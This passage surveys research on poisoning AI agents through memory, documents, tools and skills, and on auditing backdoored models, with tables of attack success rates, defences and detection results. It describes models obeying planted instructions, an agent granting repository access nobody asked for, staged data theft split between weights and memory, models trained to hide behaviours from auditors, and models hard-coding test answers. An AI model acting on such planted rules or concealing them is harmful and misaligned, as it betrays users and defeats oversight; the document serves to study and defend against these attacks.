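Pulipaka and colleagues multiplied three rates for five of the six models. For GPT-5.4 and false preferences or beliefs, the result is 94.0% × 95.7% × 45.6% = 41.0%. The table gives the rates for one fixed version of the attack and related requests, with 100 cases in each row.

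| Model | Subject of the false note | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Used, if retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Preference or belief | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Preference or belief | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Preference or belief | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preference or belief | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
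| Kimi K2.6 | Preference or belief | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Action | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Action | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Action | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Action | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Action | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

For unrelated requests, the end-to-end rate was at most 1% for preferences and beliefs and at most 5% for actions. A tester who picks tasks at random will therefore usually see the assistant behave normally, even if the false note is already in its memory.

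Claude's rate for actions is low (3%) only because it rarely saved such notes; it acted on all three that it did save. A firm that switched to Claude but kept its existing notes would lose much of that protection. In a separate test, where the researchers put the false notes directly into memory, Claude carried out the planted action in 60% of related tasks.

Claude also often told the user when it found a suspicious instruction in a document, which gives a firm something to investigate. The other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the instruction. In some examples, GPT-5.5 and Kimi recognised the attack in their written reasoning but didn't warn the user, so an auditor would have to read the reasoning to learn of the attempt.

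How often a model saved false notes also depended on the harness. GPT-5.5 saved nearly all of them in a harness modelled on OpenAI's own product, but fewer in those modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. The researchers also repeated some successful attacks by hand on public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases and Kimi in 22. Because these attacks had already worked, the figures show only that the results carry over to real products.

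### Warnings, scanners and probes

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways of stopping the assistant from saving the false notes, including a plain warning in the system prompt not to form memories from outside content, a longer warning that a program had improved by trial and error, and a label marking the document as untrusted. The table shows how often the assistant still saved false notes about preferences and beliefs. The first figure in each cell is for the original attack, and the second is for a version adapted to the defence.

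| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude | Gemini | Kimi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Plain warning | 96.8 / 93.2% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 89.4 / 96.6% |
| Improved warning | 0 / 2.6% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% |
| Marked document | 69.6 / 84.0% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% |
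| Plain warning and marked document | 16.0 / 26.4% | 1.8 / 2.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

The plain warning gave four of the six models almost no protection. The stronger defences stopped the attack on Claude and Gemini, but none worked on all six models. The improved warning seemed to work very well until the attacker adapted to it, after which Kimi saved almost two thirds of the false notes. A firm that relies on such a warning needs to test it again whenever it changes models. Neither warning stopped assistants from saving notes when users directly asked them to.

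A scanner can also filter documents before the assistant reads them. The best scanner, a Gemma model with 26 billion weights, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and none of the clean ones. It also located the planted text about 96% of the time, so a firm could cut out that text and keep the rest. However, these tests used 20 fixed templates for the planted text, so a firm would still need to test the scanner against an attacker who rewrites the text to get past it.

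The attack may also be detectable from the model's internal signals. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight models to distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones. They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

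The best single-layer probes had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model. These scores are very good, but a firm can't work out from AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect. Suppose a probe catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, the firm will investigate over 500 clean documents for every poisoned one it catches.

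How well a probe trained on one model worked on another depended on how the researchers processed the two models' signals. After a simple compression of both models' signals, the probe scored 0.48 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. When the researchers first rotated one model's signals to match the other's as closely as possible, it scored 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes of the same simple kind trained directly on the second model. Rotation saves some training, but the auditor still needs the second model's internal signals.

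The six models in this test were not the ones in the main experiment, and most customers couldn't run such a probe on GPT-5.5 or Claude. The test also applied the probes to the document when the assistant was about to save the note, so it doesn't show whether a probe could recognise the short note itself three months later.

### What a single session reveals

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tracked poisoned text through five open-source memory systems. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna a series of office tasks, each in a new session, and added the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session. Four of the systems stored at least part of the text in about 98% or more of runs, and the fifth in 61%. But the agent carried out the attacker's goal during that first session in only 21–25% of runs, so someone reviewing its behaviour in that session would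 usually have seen nothing wrong.

The agent then acted on the stored text in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Rewording the text to suit each system raised this to 9–46%. In one system, Graphiti, the reworded text affected only 4% of first sessions, but it was stored in memory every time and changed the agent's behaviour at least once in 30% of the series.

A reviewer of the later session sees the order but not the source of the preference behind it. If the purchasing assistant orders from Halden in June because of a saved preference, the June log contains a note and an order that both look reasonable. The web page that led to the note appears only in the March log, which contains no order. Lin and colleagues make the same point about checks that look at one exchange at a time. To connect the two logs, an auditor needs a record of where the note came from.

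Tests should also use a memory like the deployed system's. When each series contained several kinds of office task, the memory system Letta had the highest rate of attacks in later tasks. After the researchers filled Letta's memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent never acted on the poisoned text. With another memory system, Memora, the agent still acted on it at least once in 45% of the series.

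### Provenance and removal tests

Provenance is the history of a record. For a note in memory, it should include the session and the document or message the note came from, the program that wrote it, and any earlier notes it draws on. It should also preserve the original wording. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, and correcting the notes made the agent rely on them less.

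In the Halden case, provenance would show that a "user preference" came from a supplier's website. A system could refuse to save such a note until the user confirms it, or check its source again when a search retrieves it. But provenance only helps if the source looks suspicious. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) tested a simulated shopping agent that remembered images uploaded by users, some of which an attacker had altered to promote certain products. Tracking provenance reduced the attack success rate only from 82% to 80%, because the altered images had come from ordinary uploads.

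Qian also tried a removal test, in which the system removes one retrieved memory, reruns the request and compares the two plans. It flags the memory if the plan changes a lot or the memory seems irrelevant to the request. Combined with a step that cleaned images before storage, the test reduced the attack's success rate to 8%, compared with 45% for cleaning alone. The full check added about 6.5 seconds to each request with five memories, or 1.8 seconds when the reruns ran in parallel.

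A removal test can show that a record influenced the answer, which reading the record can't. It doesn't show that the influence was improper, since a genuine note about a tight budget should also change the plan. The auditor has to use a request that retrieves the record, such as the one for forty chairs, and repeat it several times because the model's answers vary.

The test can fail when a record has copies. If two notes favour Halden, removing either one leaves the other, and the order stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned text did spread to new records in all five memory systems. Without the rewording, 13–32% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned text got it from both the original record and later ones. An auditor should therefore also remove related records as a group, or compare the answer with one from an empty store.

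### Removing the rule

If the Halden rule is in a document or a memory note, replacing the model leaves it in place. The new model may be less likely to follow the rule but still receives it. Deleting the original web page or email doesn't remove a note already saved in memory.

Rebuilding the store from records of known origin, as Matsuoka recommends, removes the rule if the rebuilt store contains no copies of it. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues with an agent that learned new skills from old ones, removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything the agent had derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. A firm without provenance records can't identify such derived entries, so it may have to restore a snapshot from before the poisoning and lose every legitimate note saved since. If it doesn't know when the poisoning happened,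 it can't be sure the snapshot is old enough.

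## Experiments that compare several placements in one system

PoisonedRAG's planted documents produced the attacker's false answer up to 99% of the time, and in another experiment, false notes in memory led GPT-5.4 to a harmful action 63% of the time. These rates don't show that documents are a more dangerous placement than memory, because the two experiments used different models, tasks and definitions of success, and gave the attacker different powers. A fair comparison would keep all of that fixed and change only where the text is planted. Several groups have attempted this, with varying success.

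### Planning, memory and tools

Feng and colleagues ran seven published attacks on a question-answering agent, a coding agent, a web agent and a driving agent. They sorted the attacks by whether they enter through the agent's planning, its memory (including any retrieval corpus) or its tools. They report that, with GPT models, triggers persisted 43.58% of the time in planning attacks, 77.97% in memory attacks and 60.28% in tool attacks.

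"Persisted" is misleading because the three figures measure how often a triggered agent did what the attacker wanted, not how long a rule lasts. They are average attack success rates for two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on three of the four agents.

The order also depends on which attacks are in each group. The tool group contains two attacks, AdvAgent, which averaged 87.7% on the GPT models, and DemonAgent, which averaged 32.9%. Tools would rank as the most dangerous placement if the group contained only AdvAgent, and as the least dangerous if it contained only DemonAgent.

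The planning group contains BadChain, which plants misleading reasoning in the model's input, and BadAgent, which in its original form alters the weights by fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues ran BadAgent only on open models, so the 43.58% comes from BadChain alone and gives no information about rules in the weights. For the DeepSeek models, the planning average across both attacks is 27.8%, below the 38.9% for memory. BadChain alone averaged 41.7% on the same models, which would put planning above memory.

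BadAgent succeeded in only 7% to 27% of triggered runs, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues' fine-tuned models made the hidden upload at least 99.6% of the time. Feng and colleagues implemented every attack as a change to one component of a shared program, which may not reproduce what a dedicated fine-tuning run can do, so BadAgent's low rate does not show that the weights are a weak placement.

Feng and colleagues' GPT comparison of BadChain with three memory attacks also involves unequal access. They classify the memory attacks as requiring inside knowledge of the system and BadChain as requiring none, so the higher rate for memory may partly reflect the extra access.

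The table shows how much the results for one attack from each group vary with the model and the task.

| Model and agent | Planning (BadChain) | Memory (AgentPoison) | Tools (AdvAgent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code | 1.0% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, websites | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 61.1% | 98.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, websites | 0% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, code | 19.5% | 16.4% | 86.5% |
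| DeepSeek V3.2, driving | 97.9% | 78.1% | 97.6% |

Each placement has the highest rate in at least one row. For example, protecting only the memory of a Claude agent would have been a good choice for code but useless for websites.

Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed these attacks. The Claude coding agent completed 85.4% of its tasks under AgentPoison, compared with 75.8% when nothing was planted. Feng and colleagues also tried a detection method, developed for stand-alone models, that looks for unusual probabilities in the tokens a model produces. It did only modestly better than guessing on agents.

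### The same text in different places

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair comparison in *Where You Inject Matters*. They planted identical text in 36 places, such as project files, emails, calendar entries and web pages, and counted only the trials in which the agent read it. The text was an instruction without a trigger, so the experiment measures how readily a model follows instructions from each place, not how well a conditional rule works there.

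The experiments on a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 also tested instructions planted at the end of the user's request and in a tool's description. The table shows how often the agent carried out four of the planted instructions.

| Place of the planted text | List all files | Write insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Delete that file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
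| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 67% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0% |

The tool description worked as well as the user's request. When an auditor has limited time, it makes sense to read such an agent's tool definitions before its data files, especially when looking for rules with serious consequences.

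Other models followed the planted text at very different rates. In project files, emails and similar places, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it at most 2.6% of the time in any of the three types of work tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it 67.0% of the time in coding and 65.3% in office workflows. *Skill-Inject* (2026) tested instructions planted in skill files and found rates from 41.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. (A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.) Some of the planted instructions were ambiguous, so following them was not always clearly wrong.

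A near-zero success rate for one attack text doesn't show that a model will resist others. In tool-use tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 almost never obeyed the standard text. The researchers then trained a small model to write more persuasive text, using GPT-4o as the target. Without further training, the small model wrote texts that succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of 30 new cases, while three standard attacks all failed. Guo and colleagues don't report the same test on GPT-5.6 or the Claude models.

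Failed attacks usually left no warning. In the tool-use tests, when GPT-5.4 read the planted text but didn't follow it, it ignored the text in 66.8% of cases and refused or flagged it in the rest. GPT-4o flagged it in only 0.7% of cases. A log without warnings is therefore weak evidence that the system contains no planted text.

### Rules that wait for a later request

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared placements that can carry text from one request to the next. They wrote 474 cases and tested each in four versions, 1,896 in all. In one version, the attack had to work immediately. In the other three, a tool result planted text in the session context (the conversation so far), in memory or in a skill, and a later harmless request served as the trigger. A language model simulated the tool results.

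The planted text was a complete instruction, an instruction missing a detail that the agent first had to get from the user, or a false fact such as a wrong account number. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over seven models.

| Placement | Complete instruction | Instruction with missing details | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (immediate attack) | 8.8% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Session context | 27.0% | 25.7% | 68.9% |
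| Memory | 32.4% | 31.5% | 40.7% |
| Skill | 39.2% | 39.0% | 58.8% |

So a model that resists an immediate attack may still act on the same request later. In one case, a user asked Qwen3.5-Plus for nearby coffee shops. The agent first asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator, gave that person access to the repository, and then listed the coffee shops. The user had supplied both details but had never asked the agent to grant access.

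False facts were the most effective form in every placement. They require no suspicious action, because the agent does what the user asked but uses a wrong value. If the purchasing assistant's memory listed another supplier's account number as Halden's, an auditor looking for odd instructions would find none.

The averages again combine very different results for individual models. For complete instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable through skills (92.6%, compared with 9.3% through session context), Gemini 3 Flash through memory (80.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 through session context (74.1%). Llama 3.3 never acted on complete instructions in a skill, but acted on 42.0% of those in the conversation.

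This comparison isolates the effect of placement less well than Guo and colleagues' does, because the wording around the harmful request also differed between placements. Text in the session context only had to remain in the conversation, while the other versions also had to get the agent to save the text. The rates for memory and skills therefore reflect both how easily a rule gets saved and how well it works afterwards.

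Li and colleagues partly separated saving an instruction from carrying it out. Agents tried to save complete instructions to memory in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved an instruction without carrying it out, the researchers gave the model another trigger in a fresh session. This raised the share of instructions saved to memory that had worked at least once from 41.0% to 85.6%. For instructions saved as skills, the share rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. If one triggered test of a memory finds nothing, a second is well worth running.

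When the trigger for false facts was delayed by 20 interactions, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% in session context, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills. A placement that seems about as dangerous as another at first may therefore be much less dangerous after a long conversation.

Three defences lowered the attacks' success rate, but none came close to stopping them. The average rate across four models was 31.8% without a defence, 21.4% with cautionary instructions and 19.8% with a monitor that marked unsafe tool results. It was 16.4% with a monitor that also checked each change to memory or skills before the system saved it.

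### Changing the experiment or the harness

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, with access to their files and accounts. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested a live installation connected to Gmail and the payment service Stripe, using accounts they controlled. They planted text in its memory, its skills and its identity files, which describe the assistant's character, its owner and its operating rules. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

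The table shows how often the attack succeeded once the planted material was in place.

| Placement | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 98.3% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Identity files | 93.1% | 91.5% | 76.2% | 60.8% |
| Text in a skill | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
| Script in a skill | 100.0% | 98.6% | 77.1% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.6 almost never followed text planted in a skill, but it ran the harmful scripts every time. Wang and colleagues average the two kinds of skill attack to get 55.4%, which doesn't reflect either result. A script runs as ordinary program code, so it works without the model following any planted instructions, and the model may never read it. Inspecting the skill's text or testing how well the model resists planted instructions would therefore miss the script.

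For Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw, text in skills succeeded 40.0% of the time and memory notes 100%. Li and colleagues found the opposite order, with complete instructions succeeding 92.6% of the time in skills and 25.3% in memory. The difference may be due to what the notes contained. Wang and colleagues' example is a false record that the owner regularly issues refunds, followed by a request for "the usual refund pass". Li and colleagues' complete instructions, however, told the agent to do something unrelated to the later request. These results don't establish which placement is more dangerous for Gemini.

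Wang and colleagues also told the assistants to wait for the owner's approval before changing memory or identity files. The assistants then accepted 5.0% of poisoned changes on average, down from 87.0%. But they also accepted at most 13.2% of legitimate changes, so an assistant protected this way hardly learns.

The harness can also affect how well each placement works. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses, with text planted in skills, emails and web pages. In OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded 55.0% of the time through skills, 45.0% through emails and 20.0% through web pages. In Nanobot, a smaller harness, they succeeded 62.5% of the time through emails and 50.0% through skills. Each channel had only 40 cases, so the 12.5-point gap in Nanobot is about five cases, and the order could easily change in a repeat.

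### When the trigger never reaches the model

A test can also find nothing because the harness removed the trigger before the model saw it. When a conversation grows too long, some harnesses drop the oldest messages, which can remove a trigger at the start of the conversation. Others cut off the end of the text, which can remove a trigger in the latest tool result. Still others replace old messages with a summary, which may lose an exact phrase but keep a subject such as a large furniture order.

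The rate at which a tester sees the hidden behaviour is a product:

P(behaviour seen) = P(trigger reaches the model) × P(behaviour, if it does)

Suppose a rule works 90% of the time when its trigger reaches it, but only one trigger in five gets through. The tester sees the behaviour in 18% of trials and may conclude that the model is fairly resistant. If no trigger gets through, the tester won't see the behaviour even in a thousand trials, however reliable the rule is.

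An agent may also never open the file that contains the planted text. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of runs, but opened code and data files in 77–88%. When it read planted text in a README or TODO file, it often obeyed. A tester who counted all runs, including those in which the agent never opened the file, would have judged these files almost harmless.

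A tester can easily check whether a trigger would reach the model by putting a harmless marker string in its place, running the complete harness, and looking for the marker in the exact tokens the model receives. A second run without the marker shows whether the string would have appeared anyway. If the trigger depends on meaning, someone also has to judge whether a summary has preserved that meaning.

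The check has to use the deployed system's template and length limits. If the test system has a lower length limit, it may cut out a trigger that the deployed system would pass to the model. The deployed system can also happen to cut out the trigger, which protects the firm until an update allows longer conversations.

### A rule split between the weights and memory

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, trained models to steal data over several sessions, none of which offers both file access and network access. When a five-character trigger appears in the first session, the agent saves it in memory with a marker meaning "collect". In a later session with file access, the agent copies the target data into memory and changes the marker to "send". It sends the data once it has network access. If the tool it needs is missing, it leaves the marker unchanged and waits.

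The trained behaviour amounts to a function:

(s, σ) ↦ (δ(s, σ), λ(s, σ))

Here s is the current stage, σ is the conditions in the session (such as which tools are available), δ gives the next stage, and λ gives the action to take. The weights hold the function, and memory holds s and the copied data.

In tests over five sessions, four models with 7 to 14 billion weights completed the whole sequence correctly in 71.7% to 94.7% of runs. In OpenClaw, two models did so in 85% of runs. Without the trigger, the models attempted the final step in at most 0.7% of runs in the main environment and 4% in OpenClaw.

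Someone who tests the model with an empty memory will see little, even with the right trigger, because the agent only saves a short note. Reading the memory will turn up an odd string, a stage marker and perhaps the copied data, but no instruction to send the data anywhere. The copied data would probably raise suspicion, but it is in memory only between the second step and the last.

In another version, the agent watched for three pieces of bad company news in any order, recorded in memory which ones it had seen, and submitted a report after the third. This worked in 97% to 100% of runs. A model could similarly be trained to count large orders in memory and favour Halden from the third one on. The memory would contain a harmless-looking number, and a test with a single large order would not reveal the rule. An assistant that has counted two orders has the same weights as one that has counted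 none, so a static weight audit could not distinguish them, although it might find the trained rule in both.

Testing the parts together can expose the behaviour. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the right note and tools for a single step, the models carried out that step 95% to 100% of the time. An auditor could run the same test with a copy of the deployed memory, but would have to copy it while the sequence was under way and provide the tools for the next step.

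Clearing the memory stops a sequence in progress, but the trigger can start it again because the rule is still in the weights. Replacing the model removes the rule but leaves any stolen data in memory. Removing one trained step breaks the sequence. When the researchers replaced the training examples for one step with harmless ones, that step failed every time, while the others mostly still worked.

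Reviewing the training examples one at a time would not reveal the full plan either, because each example covers only one session. Dai and colleagues recommend tracing behaviour and data across sessions, but they did not test any defence.

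## Tests of auditors who examine the model

Researchers who plant a hidden behaviour know its trigger, so they can measure the behaviour directly, but the auditor of a real model doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Several groups have put auditors in roughly that position by giving them altered models without telling them what to look for.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, need no trigger, while others depend on a cue. For example, four models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but respond normally to everyone else, and four express scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

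The researchers trained half of the models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other half on invented documents that described it. Many models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained all the models not to admit it. The milder training used corrected answers, while the stricter training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

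The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model running as an agent. It could chat with the model under test, set that model's system prompt and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the auditor made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the behaviour. Each combination of tested model and tool got 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
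|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
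| Steering the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and they helped only when a second model generated varied prompts and returned all the answers together. On its own, the agent never tried raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could have.

The models that favour Anthropic researchers come closest to having a hidden trigger. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting. But when a tool made the models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different laboratories and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could try the same thing on the purchasing model and might notice a surprising number of invented orders above €10,000.

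All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so these results don't include a false-positive rate. An agent that has to make ten guesses will also name ten behaviours in a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours instilled by this narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that develop more gradually, which would make their models easier to audit than some real ones. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might well do better.

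### Interpretability tools and concealment

Five of the tools read or changed the model's internal signals. One was a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks those signals into features that each correspond roughly to a concept. On models taught with documents and given the milder concealment training, the agent succeeded in 46.9% of runs with these tools and 40.2% without them. On models taught with conversations, it succeeded in about 34% of runs with or without them.

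The benefit disappeared on models given the stricter concealment training. The agent did slightly worse on these models with the five tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on those taught with documents and 3.8 on those taught with conversations. The models taught with conversations and given the stricter training were the hardest to audit. The agent's success rate on them averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool added more than 2.1 points.

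The investigator agent caused some of these failures. Some models had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder gave the agent a good lead by finding features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false confessions.

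When an interpretability tool helped, a black-box tool that needed fewer resources often did as well. The agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes internal signals in ordinary language. It did so in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

### A trigger partly in the system prompt

The auditor in AuditBench receives a model without the documents, tools or memory of a deployed system. The only other part of a deployed system present during the audits was a system prompt that identified each model as PRISM-4, made by a fictitious company called Nexus Research. The prompt didn't mention the hidden behaviour, but the training documents had described it as PRISM-4's, and the researchers found that the models showed it when prompted to be PRISM-4.

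The rule is therefore in the weights, but part of the trigger can be in the system prompt. Someone who tested the same weights under another name might see less of the behaviour. If someone had trained the Halden rule to depend on the purchasing assistant's product name, an auditor who ran the model with a blank system prompt could place many large orders without activating it.

### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

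AuditBench asks for a description of the behaviour. The scanner by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, looks for the trigger itself, in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often respond by reproducing the examples that poisoned them.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
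3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece by its effect on the model.
4. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

Leaving out some technical corrections, the score of a candidate string x is an average over test questions p:

L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

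A measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate. In poisoned models it is low for the real trigger, because the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next words, which falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer, which also falls. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the relative importance of the three signals in the score, and a low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger.

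Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these (87.8%) and missed five, where the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. The remaining six models wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of these triggers didn't resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

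The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the result from such a small sample is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%.

An auditor can search for candidate triggers without knowing the hidden behaviour, but the last step requires a measure that can detect it. For the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the model's answers became, and for insecure code they used a program that finds security flaws. An auditor looking for the Halden rule would have to replay purchases with each candidate string and compare the suppliers chosen. If the trigger is an amount of money, there may be no particular string to recover.

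Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers meant to identify a model, and that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines whether a poisoned model also reproduces its trigger when the trigger is a topic. The test model reacted to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of its 512 freely generated texts was related to the hidden rule, and that text, an ordinary question about a book title, would not have activated it. The texts were short and came from a single sampling setting, so this tests the scanner's premise rather than the complete scanner.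 It still suggests that the scanner would get few useful texts from such a model.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the auditor knows the hidden behaviour and wants to find the subject that triggers it. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model favours Halden and want to know when. Their methods, which use the model's internal signals, recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

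### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort on such detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and had research teams look for planted triggers in models for images, text and other uses. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches.

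In weight analysis, auditors look for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. This method is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large models, because a planted rule changes too little of the total weights to stand out. In trigger inversion, auditors work backwards from the model to an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. This takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

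Reese and colleagues describe the traditional methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers based on concepts or context are subtle. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results are largely consistent with this. Their scanner tries only strings that the model has reproduced, instead of searching all possible inputs, and the triggers they tested were fixed strings in models with at most 14 billion weights.

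The programme also found natural trojans, its term for triggers that nobody planted. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit this shortcut just like a planted trigger. Such a finding is hard for an auditor to classify because the trigger works, so it is hardly a false alarm, but it is not evidence of tampering.

### Editing fewer than ten neurons

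Small changes are hard to find in a large model, and this matters because a very small change can be enough to plant a hidden trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited models directly, using a method they call Lazarus. They looked for neurons (small computing units in the network) that contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs. They then changed the weights of a few of these neurons so that each would stay nearly inactive until the trigger appeared and then push the model towards one token of a command. The method therefore edits about one neuron per token in the command.

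Researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights for command-line work. With the edit fitted to only 23 examples, the model produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger. In a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, 23 examples gave a rate of 51.0% in triggered sessions, and about 2,400 examples raised it to 83.7%.

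The researchers measured these rates on recorded sessions by checking whether the model would predict the command at the right point. The rates don't show how often an agent acting freely would carry out the command.

Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of the edits. The edited Qwen models completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks and the original completed 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Microsoft's trigger scanner might not help either, because it relies on memorised training examples, and a direct edit to seven neurons may not leave any.

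### Detecting the edits without a reference copy

Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They first ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as agents, giving each two hours per checkpoint to decide whether somebody had tampered with it. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model but had no original copy to compare it with.

Astra flagged 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints and only one of the 103 clean ones. It gave no verdict on the other 102 clean checkpoints, and it never declared any checkpoint clean. Opus declared 96 of the clean checkpoints clean, but also 47 of the edited ones.

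The researchers then built an automatic detector with five measurements. Two are general measurements that look for neurons with unusually large or small weights, and they came from studying how language models had identified the edits. The other three look for patterns that Lazarus is known to create, such as a neuron whose output points towards a single token. The two general measurements together caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints but also flagged 32.3% of clean ones. Adding the other three reduced the false-positive rate to 9.7% without changing the detection rate.

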